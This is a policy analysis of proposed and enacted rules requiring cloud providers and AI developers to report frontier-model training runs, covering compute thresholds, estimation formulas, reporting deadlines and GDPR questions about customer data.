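Commerce estimated that the whole draft would cost industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because Commerce did not know how many resellers there were. It assumed 25 affected providers for the low estimate and 1,837 for the high one. The higher number includes every American telecommunications reseller, although Commerce thought most of them would be unaffected. Handling the AI reports and the paperwork from foreign resellers accounted for about 9% of each estimate. Most of the high estimate was for running the identity checks and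 keeping them up to date.

Commerce estimated that a single AI report would take a provider an average of 20 minutes. That might be long enough to copy out the account details, but hardly long enough to obtain and check a customer's four-year history of security breaches. Commerce also put the government's own costs at $409,200, based on two officials each spending ten hours on each of 500 notifications at $102.30 an hour. Those numbers multiply to $1,023,000, and the published total would fit 200 notifications. Either total is small for a government programme, and a provider with a handful of frontier customers could easily afford the reporting even if each report took several days.

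Commerce had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 order.

### The September 2024 draft for developers and cluster owners

Eight months after the first draft, BIS proposed requiring another set of reports in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would have applied to some cloud providers, as headlines said, but as owners of clusters or developers of their own models. It would not have required them to report on their customers.

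An American company had to notify BIS if it did either of two things, or planned to within six months:

- carry out a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, whose machines were linked at more than 300 gigabits per second.

The connection speed matters because machines training one model constantly exchange results, which makes a large group of slowly connected machines much less useful. BIS also counted a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in training, as two operations, so that a company could not halve its total by counting them as one.

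Suppose an American cloud company builds a cluster of 120,000 H100s and leases it to OpenAI for a run of 2 × 10^26 operations. The cloud company would notify BIS of the cluster, and OpenAI would notify BIS of the run. BIS might well guess that the run used that cluster, but the cloud company would not have to name its tenant. If the tenant were a French developer with no American presence, it would not have to notify BIS. BIS would learn of the run only from the cloud company, which the January draft would require to report the developer as a foreign customer. Together, the two drafts would have had American developers report on themselves and cloud companies report on foreign developers.

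The threshold for reporting a cluster was high. At 34% of peak speed, a cluster just above it would complete a run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks. A cluster of 40,000 H100s would need about three months, and its owner would not have had to report the cluster. An American developer would still have had to report the run.

#### What BIS would have asked

The first notification only had to identify the activities. BIS would then send questions, and the draft required them to cover the company's training of large models and the security around it, who owned and held the model weights, the results of red-team tests (organised attempts to find flaws in a model), and anything else bearing on safety or national security. The specific topics all concerned models, but the 2023 order also required companies to report the location and total computing power of each cluster, so BIS would presumably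 have asked cluster owners for those.

The list was open-ended, so BIS could perhaps have asked a cluster owner who its tenants were. But the draft did not require cloud companies to collect that information or to report it without being asked.

BIS expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total and thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. With 15 companies, that would be about 330 hours each, far more than the 20 minutes Commerce estimated for a report on a foreign customer's training run. The difference is mostly reasonable because a developer has to explain its security and safety tests in detail. BIS considered the burden acceptable because all the companies were large and well funded.

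BIS invited comments on the thresholds, how often companies should report, and how it should store information it called "extremely sensitive". It does not appear to have published a final rule before the order was revoked in January 2025.

### SB 1047's duties on cluster operators

California's vetoed bill differed from both federal drafts. It covered American customers as well as foreign ones and did not require operators to report training runs as they happened. Its duties applied to anyone operating a cluster with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second.

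They began when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model". Initially this meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The operator then had to obtain:

- the customer's identity and its business purpose for using the cluster;
- its means and source of payment, including card, account and transaction numbers;
- the email address and telephone number used to verify its identity.

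Each time the customer came back for more computing power on that scale, the operator would have had to check the information and reassess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It would also have had to keep the IP addresses from which the customer used or managed the account, with the date and time of each access.

The bill handled the difference between capacity and use better than the January draft did. An operator's duty to question a customer depended on the amount of computing power, which the operator can calculate from its own records. The operator had to form a view about training only after asking. A company that rented a huge cluster to serve an existing model would therefore still have had to identify itself and explain its purpose.

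However, the state would have received these records only if the Attorney General asked for them, and officials would have had little reason to request those of a developer they had never heard of. The records would have been most useful after an incident, or when the Attorney General already doubted a developer's account of its training.

Operators would also have needed the ability to shut down a customer's work. A California State Assembly bill analysis included this among the know-your-customer (KYC) requirements, but it is a means of enforcement and would not have given the state any information about the customer.

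The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2024), a digital-rights group, objected on privacy grounds to the customer checks in an early version of the bill, and said it was unclear which state bodies could request the records. The final version partly addressed the privacy problem by letting operators ask corporate customers for company contact details instead of an employee's identifying details. However, it kept the provision on access logs, which can identify individual employees just as well.

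### The Egan and Heim scheme

Egan and Heim published the first of these proposals in 2023. They suggested an initial threshold at about the amount of computing power used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were then among the leading models. Only a handful of models would have reached it. The scheme would have covered both American and foreign customers.

The checks would have been more detailed than Commerce's. The provider would collect a company's proof of incorporation, legal form, registered office, articles of association and tax number, and lists of its directors, senior managers and board members. For key personnel and owners, it would record aliases, place of birth, nationality and a government-issued identification number, in addition to the dates of birth and home addresses mentioned earlier. It would also ask for a general description of what the computing power was for, and ask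 about anyone the customer was subletting it to. This is a lot of information to hold about individuals, but Commerce would have required its shorter list from every foreign cloud customer.

Most of these files would never have gone to the government, since only "high-risk" customers called for a report. The government would define the profile, and Egan and Heim list possible factors for it:

- appearing on a sanctions list or on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions;
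- strong links to a country of concern, for example through owners, directors, IP addresses or large transfers of data;
- funding from an unclear source;
- asking for much more computing power than developers typically use for the most advanced models.

The factor about links could produce many false alarms. A director's current affiliation with a research institution in a country of concern would count towards it, so a cautious provider might report an ordinary research company. The factor about computing power is more promising because an American developer planning the largest training run so far would seem to meet it. The government could then have learned about domestic frontier models that the January draft left out. But a developer training its third model of the usual frontier size might go unreported, even though its file would be complete.

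Egan and Heim do not specify what a report would contain. The provider would presumably send part of the customer's file and explain why the customer matched the profile.

They do not estimate the cost in dollars but expect the burden to be low, since the scheme would affect few customers and the providers are large. Their comparison with banking gives some reason for caution, because they cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. But banks check far more customers, and the cost for cloud companies would depend mainly on keeping the threshold high.

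They also expected an industry backlash if the scheme seriously affected customers' privacy, so they would limit providers to information from orders and bills. They warned that customers might move abroad if the United States acted alone, and would therefore seek similar rules in allied countries.

The US government never adopted Egan and Heim's scheme, but Commerce's January 2024 draft resembles one of its suggestions. They had proposed light identity checks for cloud customers in general, under the 2021 order, and fuller duties for those at the frontier. Commerce's draft also had two levels, but both applied only to foreign customers, and it would have required providers to report every large training run it covered, whether or not the customer looked suspicious.

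### The four designs compared

| Design | Who reports | About whom | Trigger | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce draft, January 2024 | American IaaS provider, including for its foreign resellers | Foreign customer | Knowledge of a deal that results or could result in training a large model with malicious cyber uses | Identity, owners, payment and access records; size and dates of the run; training and security practices; past breaches |
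| BIS draft, September 2024 | American developer or cluster owner | Itself | A run above 10^26 operations, or a cluster above 10^20 operations per second linked at more than 300 Gbit/s | The activity, then answers on training, security, model weights and safety tests |
| SB 1047, cluster section | Cluster operator, only on the Attorney General's request | Any customer | Use of enough computing power to train a covered model | Identity, purpose, payment, contact details and access records; the operator's assessment of whether the customer meant to train |
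| Egan and Heim, 2023 | Compute provider | Any customer matching a high-risk profile | Computing power at about the level of GPT-4, plus the profile | Not specified; probably drawn from the file on the company, its owners and its purpose |

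## How can a provider tell that a customer is nearing a threshold?

A compute provider can use its billing records to calculate the most training a customer could have done. Finding out how much the customer actually did is harder, because that depends on how efficiently the customer's software runs, what else the customer uses the chips for, and whether part of the model was trained somewhere else.

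### The formula

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain to developers how to estimate their training compute. One of the two methods needs only facts about the hardware, so a provider can use it too:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute in FLOP is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the time they are in use in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the utilisation, the average share of peak speed that the chips reach. Utilisation stays well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period and adds the results.

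A provider could estimate a customer's compute use from the chip-hours on an invoice. One of the guidelines' examples does the same calculation for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. With a peak of 989 teraFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second) and 50% utilisation, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The other method estimates training compute from the size of the model and the amount of text it trains on. For many large language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of training tokens (short pieces of text). A model with 400 billion parameters and 5 trillion training tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A provider normally knows neither number, but an authority that had both could compare the result with the provider's chip-hours.

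A provider's estimate of training compute will seldom match the developer's exactly. The European Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes to be accurate within 30%, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took slightly more than 10^25. An authority should expect gaps of that size and look into much larger ones.

### A worked example

A cluster of 16,384 H100s, each running at up to 989 teraFLOP/s, has a peak speed of about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP per second, or 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP per day. A customer that reserved this cluster would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 18 days and the American figure of 10^26 after about 179.

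The table repeats the calculation at 30% and 100%, and for a much smaller cluster of 758 H100s.

| Cluster | Utilisation | FLOP per day | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 H100s | 30% | 4.2 × 10^23 | 24 days | 238 days |
| 16,384 H100s | 40% | 5.6 × 10^23 | 18 days | 179 days |
| 16,384 H100s | 100% | 1.4 × 10^24 | 7 days | 71 days |
| 758 H100s | 30% | 1.9 × 10^22 | 515 days | 14 years |
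| 758 H100s | 40% | 2.6 × 10^22 | 386 days | 10.6 years |
| 758 H100s | 100% | 6.5 × 10^22 | 154 days | 4.2 years |

The smaller cluster is the size at which the November 2026 export rule starts to apply. (The earlier figure of about 750 assumed a peak of 1,000 teraFLOP/s; at 989 teraFLOP/s, it is 758.) At 40% utilisation, such a cluster needs more than a year to reach even the lower threshold, so a provider that checks a customer against the export limit learns very little about whether that customer is nearing a training threshold.

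The 40% figure is a fairly ordinary assumption. Heim and Egan (2023) used it in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Commerce Department, to calculate that 48,000 H100s would take 60 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. They put the cost at about $350 million or more, at $5 per chip-hour.

A provider could use its billing software to flag customers whose chip-hours approach a threshold. At 40% utilisation, one H100 does about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours and 10^26 takes about 70 million. The provider could set an alert at some fraction of those totals without measuring anything new, and reduce the hours in proportion for faster chips.

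### What the bill leaves open

A provider's billing and order records cover the chips, hours, location and networking. The provider has to ask about the rest or infer it.

In the example, the customer reaches 10^25 FLOP on day 7 at 100% utilisation and on day 24 at 30%. A provider that assumes 100% will rarely recognise too late that a customer is nearing the threshold, but it will overestimate a typical customer's total compute by a factor of two or three.

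A customer can reach a threshold sooner by training with shorter numbers, because chips process them faster. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and the European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its format. At the same 40% utilisation, the customer would reach 10^25 operations in about 9 days with 8-bit numbers, instead of 18. The minimum, with 8-bit numbers and 100% utilisation, is under 4 days. TPP avoids this problem because it multiplies speed by the number of bits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers have trained large models in 8-bit format, so a provider could not reliably take short numbers as a sign of inference.

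The same 16,384 chips could be serving a finished model, which would add nothing to the customer's training total. But some inference does count toward the legal threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer has to include the computing power it used to generate private synthetic data (training material written by a model), even for examples it later threw away. A customer that uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP to generate practice problems and 8 × 10^24 to train on them has passed the 10^25 threshold, although its training run alone has not.

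The guidelines also exclude some work that a provider might count as training, such as failed experiments and exploratory research. Developers may exclude operations that their software repeats to save memory. Even with perfect measurements of every chip, a provider would still need the developer's help to calculate the figure the law requires.

A provider's records may not cover all of a model's training. A developer might do 9 × 10^24 FLOP of training on its own machines and then rent a cluster for another 2 × 10^24. The finished model is over the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the provider has supplied only a fifth of that amount. Developers can also split training across several providers, and then no provider can calculate the total from its own records.

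### What providers can observe without reading customer data

Heim and colleagues sort the available information into levels, from the invoice down to the customer's code.

| Level | What the provider can observe | What it can estimate | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Chips, hours, networking ordered | The most compute the customer could have used | Use unknown |
| Cluster | Power, traffic between machines and to the outside | Whether the machines are busy and work on one job | Power does not rise in step with useful work |
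| Machine or chip | Activity of the chip's cores, memory traffic, operation counts | Utilisation, and probably the type of work | Not every provider collects it |
| Workload | Code, data, settings | The actual model and dataset | Providers normally cannot inspect it |

A provider could replace the assumed utilisation in the formula with measurements at the cluster and chip levels. If a customer's chips sat idle for a third of the month, for instance, the provider could see that from their power consumption and lower its estimate.

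Network traffic and the links between chips could also help distinguish training from inference. In a big training run, thousands of chips do the same thing at the same time, stop to exchange results, and start again. Heim and Egan expect heavy traffic across the whole cluster and little going in or out. A cluster that serves users sends a constant flow of small messages to many internet addresses, and its activity may dip at night. Inference also needs fast links only within small groups of chips, so a customer that pays for fast links between all 16,384 of its chips probably plans to train a model.

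These signs are less clear than they were in 2023 because developers now do more of their training by reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results. Making the attempts is computationally the same as inference, and may not need every chip to work in step. Heim and colleagues foresaw that the signs would change with training methods, and said providers would have to keep updating their tests.

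#### How accurate are the tests?

Heim and colleagues cite a set of experiments in which software trained on chip-level data recognised AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. They doubt it would do as well in a commercial data centre, because the experimenters ran most of the workloads themselves on a small range of machines, while real customers use much more varied software and hardware.

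*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) used power draw alone to tell training from inference and from other work. The data were 930 five-second samples from a single H200, a successor to the H100, running 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. The method was 97% accurate, including on models that were new to it. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one chip in a laboratory, and a provider would need the method to work on thousands.

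Even a small error rate matters when few customers are training frontier models. If a provider has 200 customers on large clusters and five are training near the threshold, a test that wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag about ten of them, twice the number of real cases. The provider could cancel out random errors by repeating the test thousands of times a day, but this would not help with a customer whose unusual but harmless software looks like training every time.

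Providers may do better by checking what a customer has told them about a workload than by guessing without that information. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) takes this approach for a single chip, using the electric current supplied to it. Its detectors use five-second samples, and a sample counts as training only if it contains at least one complete optimiser step, when the model's parameters are updated.

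That could be too short for a frontier run. If the 400-billion-parameter model above takes in 16 million tokens per step, each step needs about 3.8 × 10^19 FLOP, which would take the example cluster about six seconds. Longer samples would presumably solve this, but researchers would have to test them on a real cluster.

There is some precedent for such monitoring. According to Heim and Egan, Amazon's cloud already uses the layer of software beneath the customer's own to detect customers who mine cryptocurrency against its terms. Large AI customers can often rent "bare metal" machines instead, on which they control all the software. Heim and colleagues say chip-level measurements are difficult to collect on these machines, though the provider still controls the network.

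### What confidential computing hides

Confidential computing makes it technically hard for a cloud provider to look at its customers' code and data. The processor keeps them in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which the provider cannot read. Heim and colleagues note that the H100 and many Intel and AMD server processors have this feature.

The provider can't see the customer's model, training data or code, so it can't check how many parameters the model has or what it trains on. Some chip-level readings may also become unavailable, because detailed activity data can reveal something about the work. But the provider still knows how many chips the customer rented and for how long, and it can measure the electricity going into the building and the traffic crossing its network. It can therefore use the same formula as before, with an assumed utilisation if it can't measure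 the real one.

A government also couldn't get the hidden information by ordering the provider to hand it over, which Heim and colleagues count as an advantage for customers worried about foreign authorities.

Confidential computing might eventually also let customers report how much compute a training run used without revealing the model. The protected area can produce a signed statement about what ran inside it, which a customer could pass to the provider or directly to an authority. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use, and that methods for checking training were less developed than those for checking finished models. One method for verifying training data still required the developer to show sensitive data to the person checking it.

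### What should count as "nearing"?

A law could define "nearing" by how much of the threshold a customer has already used, how much compute it has reserved, or what it says it will do. The choice strongly affects who gets reported and how much warning the authority gets.

#### A share of the threshold already used

Heim and Egan suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold before completing its identity checks, the provider would cut off its access.

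In the example at 40% utilisation, the customer would pass 80% of 10^25 on day 15, less than four days before reaching the threshold itself. It would pass 80% of 10^26 on day 143, about five weeks before reaching that threshold. The same percentage can therefore give very different amounts of warning, and a bigger cluster shortens the time further.

False alarms come mostly from long-term customers. If the provider assumed 100% utilisation, a company running a chatbot on 758 H100s would seem to pass 80% of 10^25 after about four months without having trained anything. Nearly every large customer would eventually pass that level. The rule would have to set when the count restarts, perhaps with each new project or after a fixed number of months. This trigger also misses customers that did much of their training elsewhere.

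#### A reservation large enough to reach the threshold

The provider can apply the formula to the contract before the customer uses any chips. The European Commission already expects developers to do something similar and estimate their compute before the main training run starts, since they have to plan and allocate the chips in advance anyway.

Long contracts make it harder to tell who is nearing a threshold, because their compute adds up quickly. About 800 H100s reserved for a year could do 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, and 321 could do it at 100%. Plenty of businesses could want that many for inference. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take ten times as many chips, so a threshold at that level would exclude many more of these businesses.

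Legislators could also limit the calculation to what the cluster could do in, say, 90 days. A customer would then need about 3,250 H100s at 40% utilisation to trigger a report at 10^25, or 32,500 at 10^26. Counting only chips with fast links to one another would remove more false alarms. But a small developer that trained slowly over a year would avoid being reported under a 90-day rule.

A reservation trigger can also miss customers that extend their contracts bit by bit. Egan and Heim note that some customers cross the threshold by buying more computing power over time, so their scheme tracks cumulative use.

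#### A customer's declaration

The customer could be required to tell the provider when it plans a training run above the threshold, possibly before it places the order. This produces the fewest false alarms, and the customer can also supply its expected utilisation, the number format, and how much training it has already done elsewhere, none of which the bill shows.

A dishonest customer can leave a training run undeclared, and an honest one can change its plans, for example by renting a cluster for inference and starting to train on it three months later. Customers would need to update their declarations regularly and face a penalty for false ones.

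| Trigger | Warning in the example, for 10^25 | Main false alarms | Main misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the threshold used | Less than 4 days | Long-running inference | Training done elsewhere |
| Reservation large enough | 18 days or more | Large or long inference contracts | Contracts extended in small steps |
| Customer's declaration | As early as the customer knows its plans | Plans that the customer later drops | False statements and changes of plan |

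#### Using the triggers together

Heim and colleagues outline a process that combines them. The provider first lists the clusters it offers that could efficiently train a frontier model. Any customer that wants one goes through identity checks and declares how it will use the cluster. The provider then runs automatic tests to check whether the use matches the declaration, and follows up where the result is unclear.

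This approach seems better than relying on any one trigger. A large reservation would lead to a question that an inference customer could answer in a few minutes, and only the answer or a later mismatch with it would lead to a report. The tests would also be simpler, since they would only have to show whether a customer that declared inference is doing something else.

For the very largest customers, though, amounts of computing power are almost useless as a trigger. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic is 1.19 million H100-equivalents, which could do 10^26 FLOP in about two and a half days at 40% utilisation. Anthropic doesn't use all of it for one training run, but by any measure of capacity both it and OpenAI are always near the threshold. An authority would learn nothing new from monthly reports of this. Those developers would have to declare each run, and billing totals would be more useful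 for finding a company that nobody had thought to ask.

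## How often and how soon must providers report?

The January 2024 draft would have given cloud companies 15 days to report a deal with a foreign customer, and the September 2024 draft would have required developers and cluster owners to file every quarter. Neither took effect. Among the rules in force, the EU AI Act gives developers two weeks to notify the European Commission, and the November 2026 export rule requires chip suppliers to report some shipments every month.

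An event-triggered report is due when something happens, such as the signing of a contract, while a periodic report is due on fixed dates. Either can cover past or future activity. A quarterly report, for example, might list the training runs a company finished last quarter, the ones it plans to start in the next six months, or both.

| Text | Who files | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce draft, January 2024 | Compute provider | 15 days for the first report, or 30 if the deal came through a foreign reseller; 15 days to answer questions; 15 days to correct an error |
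| BIS draft, September 2024 | Developer or cluster owner | Every quarter; 30 days to answer questions; 14 days to complete an incomplete filing; 7 days to clarify an answer |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Developer | Two weeks after the model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after the developer learns that it will |
| BIS rule, November 2026, on shipments | Chip supplier | Every month |
| BIS rule, November 2026, on existing customers | Data centre | A licence by 17 February 2027 |

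### The January 2024 draft

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave providers 15 calendar days to report a deal, counted from the deal "occurring" or from when the provider or reseller had knowledge of it. The text has no rule for which date counts if they differ. It is probably the later one, since a provider had no duty to report until it knew about the deal.

Signing a contract was enough to start the 15 days, so Commerce could receive a report before any training began. If a customer's plans grew during the contract, the deal became reportable at that point.

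Foreign resellers had 15 days to report to the American provider, also counted from the deal or from when they learned of it. But the provider had to pass the report on within 30 days of the deal itself. If a reseller learned six weeks into a contract that its customer was training a large model, the provider would already have missed its deadline. This looks like a drafting error that Commerce would have fixed in a final rule.

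After any report, Commerce could ask for more information, and the provider had 15 days to answer. The draft set no time limit for Commerce to ask. The maximum civil penalty for missing a deadline was $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the deal, whichever was greater. At $5 per chip-hour, renting 16,384 H100s for 200 days costs about $390 million, so the maximum penalty for that deal would have been nearly $800 million.

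The draft tied reports to deals, so later training runs under a long contract could have gone unreported. A foreign developer that reserved a cluster for three years might train four large models on it. The provider would report the contract once, with the expected dates of the first run, and the draft did not clearly require another report for each later run.

### The September 2024 draft

The second draft, in the Federal Register, required companies to file notices by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Each notice had to cover activities planned for the following six months, so the one due on 15 April would include everything planned up to 15 October. According to BIS's explanation of the draft, companies also had to report what they had done during the quarter. A company that planned well ahead would normally mention a training run in two notices before starting it.

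BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. If BIS told the company that a filing was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to complete it, and another 14 if something was still missing. It would have seven days to clarify an answer, but could ask for longer.

A company that had filed once but had nothing more to report had to say so on each filing date for the next seven quarters. After that, it could stop filing until it had something new to report. These "nothing to report" filings would have helped BIS tell a company that had stopped training from one that had stopped filing, but would not have helped with companies that had never filed.

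BIS had collected similar information once before, in a mandatory survey it sent to developers in January 2024. BIS proposed quarterly filing to get timely information on a schedule companies could plan around, and asked for comments on the frequency.

### The deadlines in force

The AI Act's two-week notification period can begin well before training ends. A developer that reserves enough chips for 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and intends to use them all on one model, already knows the model will pass the EU threshold, so it can't wait for the final count. But if a developer adds an unplanned extra stage of training, it may only find out when the total gets close to 10^25 FLOP.

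Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes the monthly reports on chip shipments as a condition of the exemption for American-owned recipients, so a supplier that doesn't file them seems to need a licence for the shipment. These reports can come long before anyone trains a model on the chips.

The 90-day period for data centres that already served restricted customers ends on 17 February 2027. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the data centre must have obtained its licence by then, and that applying for one is not enough. An operator that applies in late January is therefore relying on BIS to decide within a few weeks. (Chips that were already in transit when the rule took effect have a separate grace period of 30 days.)

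If a Chinese company was already renting 16,384 H100s abroad on 19 November 2026, it could run them at 40% utilisation and do about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the 90 days before the deadline, five times the EU threshold.

An operator needs a licence before it provides access under a new arrangement above the BIS limit, but it may not know exactly when it needs one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule leaves unclear whether an operator must add up the access it gives to separate restricted customers. If two unrelated Chinese customers each rent 400 H100s from an operator, it might have needed a licence when the second one signed, or it might not need one.

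### One training run on a calendar

Suppose the customer with 16,384 H100s signs its contract on 30 January, starts training on 1 March and stops on 17 September, after about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The table shows when each filing would be due if the two lapsed drafts were in force. No single customer would trigger every filing, because providers report on foreign customers, while American developers file the quarterly notices.

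| Date | Day of training | Event or filing |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | −45 | Developer's quarterly notice, if it has already planned the run |
| 30 January | −30 | The customer signs the contract |
| 13 February | −16 | Developer's EU notification, if it knew by signing that the model would pass 10^25 |
| 14 February | −15 | Provider's report on a foreign customer |
| 1 March | 0 | Training starts; provider's report, if the deal came through a foreign reseller |
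| 19 March | 18 | The run passes 10^25 |
| 2 April | 32 | Developer's EU notification, if it learned this only on passing 10^25 |
| 15 April | 45 | Quarterly notice; the first one, if the developer planned the run after 15 January |
| 15 July | 136 | Quarterly notice |
| 27 August | 179 | The run passes 10^26 |
| 17 September | 200 | Training ends |
| 15 October | 228 | Quarterly notice covering the end of the run |

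If planning starts early and the customer is open about the run, the authority hears about it before it reaches 10^25 under all three texts. The provider's report is the most likely to be late, because the provider depends on what the customer tells it. If the customer says it is running a chatbot and the provider discovers the training on 1 May, the report is due on 16 May, two months after the run passed 10^25 but more than three months before it reaches 10^26.

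After the October notice, an American developer with no further plans would file its seven "nothing to report" statements. The last would be due in July, about 22 months after training ended.

One of the 2026 proposals suggests a half-yearly list of every customer's compute. Such a list would include this customer at least once before the run ended, but possibly not until after the run passed the 10^26 mark, since one list might come out just before training started and the next just after day 179.

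#### A faster cluster

These deadlines work much less well for the largest clusters. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 100,000 newer chips, each with a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, performs 10^25 operations in about 31 hours and 10^26 in about 13 days.

A provider that learns of such a run on its first day and takes the full 15 days to report will do so after the customer has passed both thresholds. A developer that learns on the first day that its model will pass 10^25, and takes the full two weeks the AI Act allows, will also notify too late. Notices under the quarterly system could come even later. If an American developer decided on 16 January to train a model and started on 1 February, it would pass 10^26 by 14 February, but its next notice would not be due until 15 April.

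Few companies could find 100,000 chips within two weeks, but one that already rents them under a long contract could switch them to a new run quickly. Legislators could address this by setting the deadline relative to the start of training, for example by requiring notice 30 days before it. The notice would then arrive before the run however fast the chips were, but developers who changed their plans late would have to wait.

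### What can an authority do with an early report?

Advance notice is most useful if the authority can still affect the run. The January 2024 draft would have let Commerce restrict foreign customers' access to American clouds, but only in response to malicious cyber activity. Providers would not have had to act until 180 days after the decision.

In the example, Commerce would receive the provider's report by 14 February. Even if Commerce decided to restrict the customer that same day, the provider would not have to comply until 13 August, two weeks before the run passed 10^26. But Commerce would first have to investigate and consult six senior officials, including the secretaries of State and Defense. If that took more than two weeks, the restriction would take effect after the run had passed 10^26. The provider could choose to stop serving the customer sooner.

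The September draft gave BIS no power to stop a training run. BIS wanted the information mainly to judge whether American industry could supply safe and reliable models for national defence, and a quarterly survey is reasonable for that. The export rule is stronger because the operator needs permission before providing the computing power.

An early report can help even an authority that cannot stop a training run, because officials could ask how the developer will protect the model's weights before they exist. But the report would describe a plan, which the developer may postpone, halve in size or drop, so a report filed six months ahead will probably contain errors. A report filed after training can give the real dates and chip-hours, but by then the model exists and someone may have released it.

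It would make sense to split the two tasks, with developers reporting their plans and providers reporting what actually happened.

### How often is often enough?

Frequent reporting takes more work, and most of the extra reports would contain little of interest. The provider in the earlier example has 200 customers on large clusters, five of which are training near a threshold. Monthly reports on all 200 customers would total 2,400 a year and take 800 hours, even at Commerce's optimistic estimate of 20 minutes each. Reporting on only those five, and only when they sign a contract or change their plans, might take a dozen reports.

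Repeated reporting also discloses more personal information, because reports under the January 2024 draft would include access records. A report filed two weeks before training starts would list few logins. If 200 engineers each log in once every working day, a monthly report would add about 4,200 entries.

If a provider reports only when something happens, the authority can't tell whether silence means that nothing happened or that the provider ignored the rule. Periodic reports have fixed due dates, so the authority can see at once when a known provider hasn't filed. A short quarterly statement, without login records, would keep most of this advantage while adding little burden.

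### Updating, correcting and closing a report

The January 2024 draft required a provider to correct a report that was "inaccurate when filed" within 15 days of learning of the mistake. This does not cover a report that was right at first and later became wrong. If the provider gives 1 March as the expected start and the customer then postpones to June, the correction duty does not seem to apply.

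Another clause might have required an update. For the purposes of the ban on false or misleading statements, it treated a company's statements to Commerce as continuing in effect until the company said otherwise. A provider that knew about the delay and didn't tell Commerce might therefore have broken the ban. But the clause's examples concerned identity checks and exemptions, and the clause set no deadline for an update. Given the size of the penalties, providers would have wanted clearer instructions.

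Under the September draft, companies would report most changes of plan in their next quarterly notice, within three months. The 14-day deadline for "corrections" applied only when BIS found a filing incomplete. A company that discovered its own mistake had no separate deadline for reporting it.

Neither draft required a closing report with the final amount of compute. Commerce would have received the provider's estimate before or during the run, and would have had to ask for the actual figure. In the "nothing to report" filings, a company confirmed only that it had no new activity to declare.

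This omission is surprising because a closing report would be the easiest for a provider to get right, since the final bill would contain all the information it needed. The provider would also need to report a cancelled run, or officials might spend months expecting a model whose training had been cancelled.

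## When is a report about a customer personal data?

Most of what an authority wants from a customer report is information about a company, like the chip-hours it used, which falls outside the GDPR. But the January 2024 draft and SB 1047 also covered details about individuals, such as the IP addresses employees log in from. The GDPR would apply to those details wherever the provider is subject to it.

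Recital 14, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the GDPR, excludes data about companies, including their names, legal form and contact details. It also confirms that the GDPR protects people whatever their nationality or place of residence. For example, the GDPR covers the login records that an American cloud company's Irish subsidiary keeps on an engineer in Toronto.

### People who act for a company or own it

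The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, reads the definition of personal data broadly. Information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them.

The CJEU's *Mgr. L. H. v Ministerstvo zdravotnictví* (2025), case C-710/23, dealt with people who sign documents for companies. An applicant wanted to know who had signed certificates for COVID-19 tests that the health ministry had bought. The ministry released the certificates but blacked out the signatories' names, signatures and positions. The referring Czech court was inclined to think recital 14 excluded such details because they were used only to show who could act for the company.

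The CJEU disagreed. Recital 14 excludes the company's own name and contact details, but not those of the people who represent it, even when they were acting professionally. The court left the Czech judges to decide whether the other contact details in the file related to an identifiable person.

In a customer report, details about the director who signed the contract or the engineer who answers the provider's calls would be personal data. An email address containing someone's first name and surname is also personal data, while a shared address such as "billing@" normally isn't. The French data protection authority also applies the GDPR to work email addresses. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) describes the authority's new guidance on when a company may work out someone's email address from their name and employer.

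The reasoning in the Czech case seems to apply at least as strongly to owners, although the case did not concern them. A report that names someone as the owner of 30% of a developer worth €2 billion reveals that their stake is worth about €600 million.

Sole traders have no company separate from themselves, so everything in a report about one is personal data, including the chip-hours. Very few will be training frontier models, since even a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about $35 million at $5 per chip-hour. Sole traders matter more for general identity checks like those in the January 2024 draft.

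#### Companies named after people

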